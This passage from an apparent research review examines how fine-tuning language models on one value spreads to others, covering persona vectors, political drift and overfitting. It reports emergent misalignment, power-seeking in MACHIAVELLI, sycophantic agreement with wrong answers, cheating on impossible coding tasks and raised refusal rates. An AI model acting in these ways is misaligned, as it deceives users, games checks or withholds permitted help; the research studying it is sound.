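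On new statements, ratings for the target value fell by about 2 points on average, while ratings for the other values moved by only 0.12 to 0.21 points. The training data included answers that kept the other values in place, so this result doesn't show that transfer is rare. It suggests that developers can protect values, at least in the trained format, by including such answers in the data.

The researchers then tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that puts less weight on personal security should be more likely to blame the writer. The researchers used GPT-4o to choose the central value in each post and predict how people who hold that value strongly or weakly would judge the dispute.

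The measured shift towards the expected verdict averaged 11.4% for Qwen, 2.9% for Llama and 0.9% for Falcon. The actual shifts are about half as large, because the measure adds the probability that one verdict loses to the probability that the others gain. For example, if the chance of "not in the wrong" falls from 60% to 50%, the other verdicts gain 10 points in total, and the measured shift is 20 points.

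The table covers six values with about 500 posts each.

| Value lowered in training | Qwen: fall in survey rating | Qwen: gain on Reddit posts | Falcon: fall in survey rating | Falcon: gain on Reddit posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal security | 1.32 | 34.4% | 2.23 | −6.4% |
| Justice and equality | 1.24 | 32.6% | 1.23 | 6.1% |
| Dependability | 1.54 | 16.4% | 1.74 | 1.3% |
| Caring | 3.20 | 5.2% | 1.05 | 2.6% |
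| Tolerance | 2.81 | −4.7% | 2.09 | 3.3% |
| Politeness and social harmony | 1.25 | −7.2% | 0.02 | 0.4% |

The survey results did not predict the verdicts well. Qwen's two largest gains in the verdicts came from values whose ratings had fallen by only about 1.3 points. Its rating for tolerance fell by 2.8 points, yet its verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Falcon learned to rate personal security lower but gave it more weight when judging the posts.

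Nie and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to a mismatch in content. The training statements were about things like saying "please" and "thank you", but the posts that GPT-4o assigned to this value were about personal boundaries and difficult relationships.

The researchers also tested the models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventures that records power-seeking, harm to others and moral violations. A player who acts at random scores 100. They used profiles that each changed five or six values at once. A profile meant to reduce power-seeking lowered Qwen's power score from 128 to 102 and its harm score from 194 to 102. However, only one of the four components of the power score fell, from 185 to 104, while money, physical power and social power each rose by about 3 to 5 points. Moral violations didn't change. A profile meant to win more points made Llama commit more violations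 and win slightly fewer points, and Falcon's results barely changed under any profile.

Risk aversion trained at low stakes has partly carried over to much higher stakes, though the test still asked for a choice between gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. The model chose the safe option 2.45% of the time before training, about 65% after SFT and about 46% after DPO.

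### Topics that the training data leave out

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) covers models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift shrank as the test questions got further from the training topics, but the models' behaviour still changed on a task that measures gender bias. Other models in the study learned from synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Their answers changed on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones or on downstream tasks. The two experiments differed in topic as well as format, so the format may not explain the difference in results.

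In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning and left-leaning answers to the same 200 economics questions and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. This is close to one-sided training on a value trade-off, since both sets of answers are defensible. A judge model then scored how far the trained models' answers on other topics leaned left or right. The table shows the average change from the original model, with negative numbers for a move to the right.

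| Model and training data | Average shift on other topics |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, right-leaning economics | −0.19 |
| GPT-4.1, left-leaning economics | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.1, right-leaning business advice | −0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, left-leaning business advice | +0.13 |
| GPT-4.1, workplace HR guidance | +0.15 |
| Gemma-3 12B, right-leaning economics | −0.04 |
| Gemma-3 12B, left-leaning economics | +0.09 |

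Training on the two sides moved answers on most topics in opposite directions, including everyday topics such as holidays and food. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The business and HR sets had only 62 and 50 examples, and any political slant in them was incidental to the advice.

Multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a judge, showed the same pattern. On an outside set of opinion-survey questions, the score moved slightly in the expected direction, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

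Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of training on them. This reproduced most of the shift on economics questions but much less of it on other topics. A developer could use such a prompt to preview, with little compute, which way training will push a model, but the preview can miss topics that the training changes.

Training separate models on opposite sides is a useful control, because fine-tuning can change political answers in ways that don't depend on the side. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' answers differed substantially from the original model's, but they had usually changed in the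 same way. A study of the Southern model alone could easily have attributed the change to Southern culture.

Some of Graham and colleagues' most alarming results raise the same problem. After training on right-leaning economics, the model's extremity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that probe for hard-right views. It rose about as much, from 0.11 to 0.31, on prompts that probe for hard-left views. Part of the change therefore looks like a greater readiness to go along with extreme prompts of any kind. Leading prompts can't fully explain it, though, because 28% of the model's answers to eight open questions about its opinion of a social group contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's.

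### From risky choices to conspiracy media

Cocola (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o to prefer either the riskier or the safer of two options. One dataset, Choices, described varied situations, such as choosing whether to explore a galaxy with exactly 100 stars or one with either 200 or none. The other, Lotteries, contained only probabilities and payoffs. Cocola then asked each copy about its ideal career, weekend and type of media.

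The model trained on risky Choices tended to give edgier answers. It became more likely to pick "alternative conspiracy media" over documentaries or independent journalism, although the training data never mentioned conspiracies. The effect was weaker with Lotteries. Cocola then retrained the risky Choices model to prefer safe options, and its risk-taking and edgier answers declined together.

Azarbal, Clarke, Cocola and colleagues describe this as a broad persona shift in their 2025 post *Selective Generalization*. That may be too strong. In the published test questions, the options range from tame to daring, so a model that has learned to take the most daring option would pick the conspiracy media even if it had no leaning towards conspiracy theories. Choices already covers much more than money, so this could be the trained habit in a new format. A better question would separate daring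 from distrust of mainstream sources, for instance by offering a choice between a war reporter's dispatches and a cosy podcast about faked moon landings.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of narrow data with broad effects, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training on bad medical advice has a similar effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on such advice. The model's score fell by 0.35 on HealthBench, a medical test, and by 0.36 and 0.46 on two general alignment tests, so the drop outside medicine was at least as large.

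The comparison with value trade-offs is limited, because insecure code and dangerous medical advice are wrong by any ordinary standard, whereas advising the accountant to accept the start-up's offer is not. There is therefore less reason to expect that training a model to give bold career advice will make it deceptive.

### Spreading good behaviour on purpose

Jagadeesh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They generated conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and avoiding unnecessary risk, in twelve fields including health, law and engineering. They then trained a model with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards better answers, and replaced 5% of the standard RL data with these conversations. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

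The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 outside tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and scores fell significantly on three.

In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, on coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, while the comparison model scored 0.136. The gains seem to depend on the reward. When the researchers used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas seven did with the original reward.

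The health data covered one subject but rewarded good behaviour in general, which is very different from training on one side of a single trade-off. The tests also treat a higher score as better, so they would miss most shifts between two legitimate values. Refusal rates do suggest some shift from helpfulness towards caution. In everyday conversations, the model trained on all twelve fields refused 2.7% of requests, compared with 1.5% for the comparison model. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, since the trained model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts that both models answered. On tests built from real user traffic, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

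Explaining the reasons for a behaviour may also help it generalise. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which documents explaining why certain behaviour is desirable improved a model's behaviour in new situations more than demonstrations alone did. The documents about factory farming and the gig economy generalised much less, perhaps because they described the world instead of how an assistant should act.

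Neither result shows whether the same narrow examples generalise differently when a model has first trained on different documents. Suppose one copy of a model trains on documents that present caution as a way to protect people's savings, and another on documents that present it as respect for expert opinion. Both then train on identical cautious advice about job offers. If the documents affect how the models generalise from that advice, the second copy might become more likely to tell a patient to follow the surgeon's recommendation, even when the operation is risky.

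### Why does some training stay narrow?

When training data leaves out some cases, a model can learn a habit that none of the examples show. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked the model to confirm it. The trained model began to confirm wrong answers as well, most often in mathematics but also on capital cities and medical advice. Adding examples that corrected users fixed the problem on divisor questions only when the corrections were also about divisors, not when they were about capital cities.

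The style of the data matters too. Graham and colleagues found that the economics answers had a weaker effect when written in ChatGPT's usual tone than in academic prose. They also rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing the facts. The resulting model scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 for pushing back against dangerous delusions, compared with 0.74 for the original. An unusual style may lead the model to adopt other opinions it associates with the kind of person who writes that way. But scores on unrelated control questions also shifted in the food-safety experiment, so the judge may have been reacting partly to the style.

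Mixing ordinary data into the training set only partly limits the effect. When half of the training data was general assistant conversations, Graham and colleagues' left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one still differed significantly on two of ten topics. Azarbal and colleagues had more success with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on a small set of well-behaved examples. With this penalty, Qwen3-8B could learn to give bad medical advice while keeping more of its good behaviour elsewhere.

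The effects of training may also stay narrower when the prompt names the wanted side. Wang and colleagues' prompts named it, and training on one trade-off carried over little to others. The prompts in the economics and risky-choice experiments named no side, and those models changed more widely. When the prompt names a side, a model can fit the data without changing its default choice. In related work on harmful data, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that models misbehaved less in later use if the training prompts had explicitly told them to misbehave, according to Jagadeesh and colleagues. Still, Wang and colleagues didn't test default choices, so their models may have changed in ways that their tests missed. A fairer comparison would train models on the risky Choices data with and without a line that asks for boldness.

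The effect of model size is unclear. The economics data moved GPT-4.1 about two to five times as far as Gemma-3 12B, but the researchers also trained the two models differently, using OpenAI's service for GPT-4.1 and LoRA adapters for Gemma. Qwen3-8B and Falcon3-7B are similar in size, yet Qwen's average gain on the Reddit posts was about thirteen times Falcon's. The model that learned to confirm wrong answers had only about 2 billion parameters.

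Studies disagree partly because they test different things. A model's description of itself can change while its choices stay the same. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered models' internal activations using descriptions of risk attitudes or broad personality profiles. The models' self-reports changed by more than the control in 31 of 40 comparisons, but their choices did so in none of 40. Steering doesn't change the weights, so fine-tuning may work differently, though Falcon's results on personal security show a similar gap. Cocola's questions about careers and media also elicit self-reports. A model that says it prefers conspiracy media might still recommend ordinary medical sources when a parent asks about vaccines.

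## Does shared structure explain the transfer?

Shared structure inside the model probably accounts for some of the transfer, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Liu and colleagues measured how similarly a model represents two values before training on either, and used this to predict how training on one would affect the other. Their best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Training examples that express several values at once could also produce much of this pattern.

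### The hypothesis and three rivals

A language model computes long lists of numbers called activations as it processes text. The hypothesis is that each value corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, and that the directions overlap. Training on one value would then push the activations along its direction, and also along any other value's direction that points partly the same way.

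Let $u_v$ be the direction for value $v$, with length 1, and suppose that the model acts more on a value the further its activations lie along that value's direction. If training on $v$ shifts the activations by $\alpha_v u_v$, then another value $w$ changes by

$$\Delta_w \approx \alpha_v\,(u_v \cdot u_w) = \alpha_v \cos\theta_{vw}$$

where $\theta_{vw}$ is the angle between the two directions. The trained value itself changes by $\alpha_v$. If the directions for caution and delayed gratification were 60° apart, training on caution would move delayed gratification half as far as caution. At 90° it wouldn't move at all, and at 120° it would fall by half as much as caution rose. The formula also predicts symmetry: for equally strong training, caution should move delayed gratification as much as delayed gratification moves caution.

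Suppose training on cautious job advice also makes a model more likely to tell a student to finish a degree. Shared structure is one possible explanation, but there are three others.

| Explanation | Why the advice to the student changed | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared directions | Caution and delayed gratification overlap inside the model | Transfer remains when the training examples are balanced on delayed gratification |
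| Mixed data | Many of the cautious answers also told the user to wait | Transfer disappears when the examples are balanced |
| General skill | The model got better at following instructions or giving a valid answer | Gains on unrelated values, and even on opposite ones |
| Broad persona | The model now plays a more responsible character | Much the same values rise whichever responsible value is trained |

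More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, so it is useful to ask how much of the transfer each one accounts for.

### Predicting transfer before training

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of representing a value, four of which need examples of the value in use. To get these examples, they had Gemini-3.7-flash write system prompts that told a model either to follow a value or to oppose it. Each base model answered questions under both kinds of prompt, and a second Gemini model removed answers that were incoherent or ignored the prompt. The examples came from neither the training sets nor the test scenarios, so the predictions didn't draw on either.

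| Representation | How it is built |
| --- | --- |
| Description embedding | A separate text-embedding model turns the value's written definition into a vector |
| Behaviour embedding | The same embedding model reads the supporting and opposing answers, and the researchers average the differences |
| Weight difference | They fine-tune one copy of the model on the supporting answers and another on the opposing ones, then subtract the weights |
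| Persona vector | They subtract the average activations on opposing answers from those on supporting answers |
| Gradient direction | They calculate how DPO would push the activations for each pair of answers, then average over the pairs |

A persona vector has to come from a particular layer of the model. For the two smaller models, the researchers took a vector from every second layer, added each one to the model's activations, and kept the layer whose vector most increased adherence to the value. For the larger models, they used the same relative depth. The choice of layer mattered little, since vectors from most other layers gave almost the same pattern of similarities.

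For every pair of different values, they then took the cosine similarity of the two representations (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite) and compared it with the corresponding cell of the transfer matrix. Persona vectors and gradient directions gave the highest correlations, up to 0.45, while description embeddings gave only 0.05.

The wording of a value doesn't reliably predict the effects of training on it. For example, the definitions of "raising concerns early" and "avoiding needless questions" both mention clarifying questions, but training a model on one could easily make it do less of the other. Examples of behaviour help to distinguish the two values because the answers that show each one look different.

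The behaviour embeddings did substantially better than the description embeddings, although both came from the same embedding model. This weakens the case for internal directions, since a behaviour embedding contains nothing about the trained model's activations or weights. Some of what persona vectors predict can therefore be predicted from the text of the answers alone. The activation-based methods still did significantly better than the behaviour embeddings, and this extra accuracy is the stronger evidence for structure inside the model.

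### How much does a correlation of 0.45 explain?

The correlation of 0.45, squared, is about 0.20, so persona vectors account for roughly a fifth of the variation in the ranks of the off-target effects. If we used vector similarity to guess which of two randomly chosen effects is larger, we would be right about 65% of the time, assuming similarity and effect size both have roughly bell-shaped distributions. With description embeddings, we would be right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

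This kind of similarity score can't correlate perfectly with transfer, because the score is the same in both directions and transfer may not be. For example, training on honesty may change caution more than training on caution changes honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated the highest possible correlation at 0.89 by making the transfer matrix symmetric and correlating the result with the original.

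That ceiling is generous, because each symmetrised cell contains part of the cell it is compared with. If symmetrising means averaging a cell with its mirror image, and $r$ is the correlation between the two, the expected ceiling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

Even a matrix of random numbers, with $r = 0$, would have a ceiling of 0.71. A ceiling of 0.89 implies an $r$ of about 0.58, so the effects are only moderately symmetric. The ceiling for any symmetric predictor would be $\sqrt{0.58}$, or about 0.76, if the asymmetry were entirely measurement noise, and 0.89 if it were entirely real. With either ceiling, most of the predictable variation is still unexplained.

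In one test, building the vectors from the actual DPO training pairs instead of generic examples didn't close the gap. The persona vectors improved only slightly, and not significantly, while the gradient directions got worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that generic examples give a clearer signal because their supporting and opposing answers differ more.

A trial run on a small model would be a much better guide to transfer than persona vectors, because different models have very similar transfer matrices. But persona vectors need no training runs, so a developer could use them to decide which values to test first.

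### Groups and combinations of values

Similarity between persona vectors also predicted whether a trained model would return to its values after a reply that violated one of them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with DPO on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a violating reply into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user say "Tell me more". Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to the trained values, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity of descriptions was 0.12, which was not significant.

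This fits the idea that similar values reinforce one another along shared directions, but it also fits the mixed-data explanation, because the training pairs for six similar values may all teach much the same behaviour. The researchers chose sets to span a wide range of similarity, so the correlation would probably be lower among randomly chosen sets.

They also used persona vectors from a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model to sort 266 values seen in Claude's conversations into four groups. This grouping, ValueMap, consists of attunement (supporting relationships and emotional growth), rigor (careful reasoning and good work), stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties) and integrity (professional norms and truth-seeking).

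The researchers tested the groups by checking whether training on values in the same group had similar effects. ValueMap scored 2.61 standard deviations above random groupings, compared with 1.62 and 0.95 for two existing schemes. Repeating the process with Qwen-3-8B gave vectors whose similarities correlated with Olmo's at 0.82, but the resulting groups matched only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. This may be because the values are spread fairly continuously, so small differences determine where a clustering method divides them.

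### Could the training data explain it?

No response pair appeared in more than one DPO training set, but a pair chosen for one value could still favor others. For example, if the preferred answer is shorter and more direct than the rejected one and leaves out a lecture, the pair could go into the set for avoiding padding while also teaching the model to be confident and not to moralize. The method that assigned pairs to values didn't penalize such overlap.

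Liu and colleagues already have the labels needed to measure this, because their judge compared every pair on all 66 values. For each training set $D_v$, the overlap with another value $w$ is

$$O(v,w) = \frac{1}{|D_v|}\sum_{i \in D_v}\big[p_w(\text{preferred}_i) - p_w(\text{rejected}_i)\big]$$

Here $p_w$ is the judge's probability that an answer fits $w$ better. A score near 1 means the training set for $v$ is also a training set for $w$, and a score near −1 means it trains the model against $w$.

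If overlap predicted the transfer matrix better than persona vectors do, the case for shared directions would be weaker. The researchers could also check whether vector similarity still helps once overlap is known, using the partial correlation

$$\rho_{SG\cdot O} = \frac{\rho_{SG} - \rho_{SO}\,\rho_{GO}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{SO}^2)(1-\rho_{GO}^2)}}$$

where $S$ is vector similarity and $G$ is measured transfer, so $\rho_{SG}$ is 0.45. With invented correlations of 0.6 between overlap and each of the other two, the partial correlation would be only 0.14. With 0.3 for each, it would be 0.40, and overlap would explain little of the result.

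The SFT experiments used newly written examples, and their results are partial evidence against the mixed-data explanation. If accidents in the existing datasets had caused all the DPO transfer, the SFT runs should not have produced a similar pattern. But the DPO and SFT matrices correlated at about 0.65, so much of the pattern doesn't depend on one collection of data.

But the synthetic answers may mix values in the same way. A model told to avoid condescension above all else will probably also hedge and moralise less. Qwen-3.6-27B also helped with both kinds of training data and with the judging, so if it associates respect for the user with directness, that association could appear in both matrices. The agreement between DPO and SFT therefore makes dataset accidents a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that some values regularly appear together in answers.

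Persona vectors have the same weakness, because they also come from answers that express several values. If answers favoring caution and answers favoring delayed gratification both tend to recommend waiting, the two vectors will be similar for that reason alone. The tendency to recommend waiting would then affect both the predicted and the measured transfer, so we couldn't tell from their correlation whether an internal direction caused the transfer.

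A balanced training set would test this more directly. Every preferred answer would show more caution than the rejected one, but half would favor delayed gratification and half immediate gratification. A cautious answer might favor immediate gratification by advising someone to take a guaranteed payment today instead of a larger but uncertain one next year. If the trained model still favored delayed gratification more than before, the judge's labels could not explain the change.

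### General skill and the "good assistant"

General skill explains some results from small models. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the second side of each value trade-off, its pick-one accuracy on the first side fell, but its score for selecting every first-side option rose from 11.7% to 24.3%. A stronger preference for the second side can't explain that rise. The model had probably become better at returning a usable list, since its original score was no better than chance. Agarwal and Choudhury's adapter arithmetic also suggested that models mainly carried over the ability to answer a dilemma from one trade-off to another.

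This explanation fits Liu and colleagues' matrix less well. Their test messages name no value and the model replies in its own words, so getting better at matching options to descriptions wouldn't help. The DPO runs are the better evidence because they started from models that could already hold a conversation.

The persona explanation comes from *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic. They argue that language models learn to simulate many characters from their original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give it.

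This account explains some otherwise strange results, such as the finding that training a model to use archaic bird names could make it claim that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses such names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century, so the model adopts other features of that period. The account also fits the narrower transfer seen when the prompt says which side of the trade-off to favor. A bold answer is weaker evidence that the assistant is bold if the user asked for bold advice, because an obedient assistant would give the same answer.

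In this general form, the persona account is compatible with shared directions. Caution and patience might share a direction because the same people tend to have both traits in the training text. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that models use the same internal features for the Assistant as for other characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds an experiment in which models trained only on third-person stories about people absorbed traits from the characters that the Assistant resembled. Those stories contained no assistant replies, so practice at answering questions can't explain the change.

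A narrower version is a rival. It claims that all the transfer runs through one trait, such as being a good assistant. Let $a_v$ be how far training on $v$ moves that trait, and $b_w$ be how strongly $w$ depends on it. Then

$$G(v,w) \approx a_v\,b_w$$

and every row of the transfer matrix would be a multiple of every other row. Training on honesty and training on caution would move the same values in the same proportions. With several independent directions, the rows would have different patterns.

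Liu and colleagues' matrices could show how well a single product fits. ValueMap's success in grouping the rows suggests that the rows differ, but a single trait could also create groups if some values move it much more than others. The matrices can't show a uniform improvement, because the test forces a choice between values that all describe a good assistant.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to the Assistant persona, and reports that Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from it while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress. As another check, researchers could remove this direction from all the persona vectors and repeat the prediction test. If the correlation fell from 0.45 to near zero, a single persona would explain most of what the vectors predict. The narrow version would be hard to defend if the correlation barely changed.

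Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. It could also explain almost any result, because some imaginable character would fit. To test it properly, researchers would need to say in advance which character a training set suggests and which other values that character holds.

### What happens when researchers change the activations?

Experiments that change a model's internals give more direct evidence of cause. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied moral, grammatical and economic senses of "good" in *Value Entanglement*. In some models, moral value influenced judgments of grammar and economic worth more than it does in people. Removing the activation vectors associated with morality corrected this, so those vectors were affecting the other two kinds of judgment.

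*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) identifies attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) linked to harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Disabling the heads for any one of these values affected the other two, because many heads served more than one value. Within the shared heads, the directions for harmlessness and honesty partly conflicted, while those for harmlessness and helpfulness were somewhat similar. Strengthening one value therefore does not necessarily strengthen another that uses the same heads.

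The similarity between harmlessness and helpfulness also makes it harder to predict transfer from geometry. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that preference models trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at choosing harmless answers. Their models were older and were trained for a different task, so the result doesn't directly contradict the similarity. But it is a reason to measure whether transfer is positive or negative instead of inferring this from geometric similarity.

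The steering results in *Constitutional Value Potentials* also support a shared component. But they fit a single broad trait about as well as they fit many overlapping value directions, because each steering direction was the main axis of fifteen other conflicts, pointed towards one of the two values. Some individual random directions also caused large changes.

None of these interventions shows that training uses the same directions. Earlier work described in *Story Imprinting* comes closer, because it used persona vectors to both track and control the changes caused by fine-tuning. A direct test for value trade-offs would be to train a model on caution while blocking changes along the part of the caution direction that overlaps with delayed gratification. If caution still improved but the transfer disappeared, the shared part would be the likely cause of the transfer. Blocking a random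 direction of the same size would show whether the intervention had simply weakened the training.

### A theory that assumes shared structure

Wang and colleagues assume in their mathematical argument that values share structure, so the argument can't show that they do. They treat each description of a value as a point and assume that a user's values lie on a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) made from weighted combinations of those points. Their upper limit on the loss is the sum of the largest average loss on the training descriptions (the anchors), a sampling term, and a distance term $L_p\varepsilon$. The distance term is the maximum rate at which the loss can change times the greatest distance to an anchor.

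With eight anchors, 1,000 examples for each and 95% confidence, the sampling term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2 \times 8/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.054$$

The version in the paper's appendix omits the factor of 2 inside the logarithm and gives 0.050. If the 1,000 examples were the total for all eight anchors, each anchor would have 125 and the term would rise to 0.15. The calculation also assumes that the examples had no influence on the model. This is true of fresh test examples but not of training data, on which a model's loss can be misleadingly low.

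Wang and colleagues don't measure the distance term, but we can estimate how large it has to be. Let $D$ be the distance between the descriptions of risk-taking and risk-aversion. In the example of the accountant with the start-up offer, suppose a well-trained model has a loss of 0.1 on "accept" when the prompt names risk-taking. When the prompt names risk-aversion, "accept" is wrong and the loss reaches 1, the maximum the theory allows. The loss changes by 0.9 over a distance of $D$, so $L_p$ must be at least $0.9/D$.

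If a new value is as far from its nearest anchor as risk-taking is from risk-aversion, the distance term is at least 0.9. Adding a training loss of 0.1 and a sampling term of 0.054 gives an upper limit on the loss of at least 1.054, which is uninformative because the theory already assumes that no loss is above 1. A description of honesty could well be even further from its nearest anchor, since the two risk descriptions at least concern the same subject. For a value halfway between the two risk descriptions, the limit would be at least 0.60, which is informative but weak.

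If the surface contains only combinations of the eight training descriptions, a description of a new value such as honesty may fall outside it, and the bound then doesn't apply. If Wang and colleagues include honesty when they define the surface but not in training, the bound applies, but $\varepsilon$ may be large.

Their second proposition is that paired training makes the bound strictly tighter, which they argue for but don't prove. Two opposite anchors do cover the line between them better than one does, but pairing isn't needed for this, because the anchors would cover it equally well if each side had been trained on different scenarios. In the appendix, they add that paired training "empirically decreases" $L_p$, but they don't report a measurement.

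### Structure in people's preferences

Human preferences may have a simpler structure than the number of named values suggests. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) analysed 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They used GPT-4o to suggest a reason for each choice and then to sort the resulting 4,469 differently worded preferences into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data.

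They report that these 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals". The figure is the share of the 4,469 named preferences that fall into the categories they kept, not the share of differences between people that 21 underlying dimensions explain. When a few categories are very common, keeping only the most frequent ones can cover most of the preferences, even if those categories are unrelated.

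The list seems to capture reasons that people recognise. When 50 raters saw the original choices and several possible reasons, they picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" only about 8% of the time. But the prompt specified stylistic reasons, and the most common categories were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). These categories provide little evidence about whether caution and delayed gratification share a structure.

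Most of the choices had two preference labels, which supports the mixed-data explanation. Someone who picks a clear answer may also be picking a thorough one, and a model trained on that choice learns from both qualities. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B and Ministral-8B on the pairs for individual categories and found significant improvement for nearly 40% of the preferences. Training for conciseness shortened answers by 60%. To test for transfer, they could score each of these models on the other 20 preferences.

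Even if people's preferences formed a small set of dimensions, models might organise them differently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. This training moved the values of earlier Llama models well away from a human reference, although newer Llama models deviated less. It moved the values of Qwen models almost directly towards the reference. The direction depended more on the training recipe than on the base model. Similarly, the side effects in Liu and colleagues' experiments depended more on the training method than on the model.

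## How can transfer be told from overfitting?

A model has overfitted when it does well on its training examples, or on tests that closely resemble them, for reasons that don't carry over to new cases. Researchers can distinguish this from transfer by testing the model on trade-offs left out of its training, and by comparing it with control models that learned the same format but no value. The experiments described so far each use some of these checks, but none reports all of them. Wang and colleagues, for example, never tested a mixed-trained model on a trade-off missing from the mix.

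### Three ways to overfit

Suppose a researcher trains a model on 1,000 scenarios about job offers and investments, always marking the cautious answer as preferred. The model could learn too narrowly in any of these ways:

| What the model ties its choices to | Example | Test that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual items | It recalls that the story about the insurance company goes with "stay" | New scenarios of the same trade-off, with near-copies of training scenarios removed |
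| A template or writing style | It picks the longer option, or the one that begins "First, consult" | The same scenarios with the options reworded, reordered or matched for length |
| One trade-off | It has become cautious about risk, but nothing else has changed | Held-out trade-offs |

A model that has memorised its training items has learned nothing it can apply to other trade-offs, so transfer will look weak. Reliance on a template can instead make transfer look strong. For example, if GPT-4o writes both the cautious options and the delayed-gratification options in the same measured wording, a model that has only learned to choose that wording will seem to have become more patient.

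If a model learns only the trade-off it was trained on, that is a problem only when the developer wanted the training to affect other trade-offs too. A bank that trains a model to be careful with savings may be glad that the model's advice on everything else stays the same.

### When a style stands in for a value

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model confuses values with style. The model sees a series of choices by an imaginary user, in which a value always comes with the same surface feature. For example, the user might always choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. These choices don't show whether the user cares about avoiding harm or just likes formal language.

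The test question swaps the features. One assistant is now informal and avoids harm, while the other is formal and promotes justice. The model predicts which one the user will choose, and its score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged a score of 0.30, and all scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Giving the models 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. Explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average to 0.33, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

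This benchmark tests learning from examples in the prompt, without changing the models' weights, so we can't infer from 0.30 how often a model trained on cautious answers learns their style instead. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

It is also debatable whether following the style is a mistake, because the examples support both rules. The researchers checked that people could match the options to the intended values, but none of their three checks with people used the swapped question, so people might score below 0.50 on it too.

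The design would work well for fine-tuning. A researcher could write every cautious training answer formally and every bold one informally, then test the model with both pairings. Suppose it picks the cautious answer 95% of the time when that answer is formal and 35% of the time when it is informal. If value and style simply add to a starting point of 50%, with effects $v$ and $s$, then

$$0.50 + v + s = 0.95, \qquad 0.50 + v - s = 0.35$$

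which gives $v = 0.15$ and $s = 0.30$. In this invented case, style affects the model's choices twice as much as caution does. A test that kept the original pairing would report 95% and miss this.

In the benchmark, each value always appears with the same style, which Ashkinaze and colleagues describe as a worst case. If only 800 of 1,000 cautious training answers were formal, the other 200 would not fit a rule based on style alone, and training on them would push the model to some extent toward learning the value.

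### What does a lower score on new data mean?

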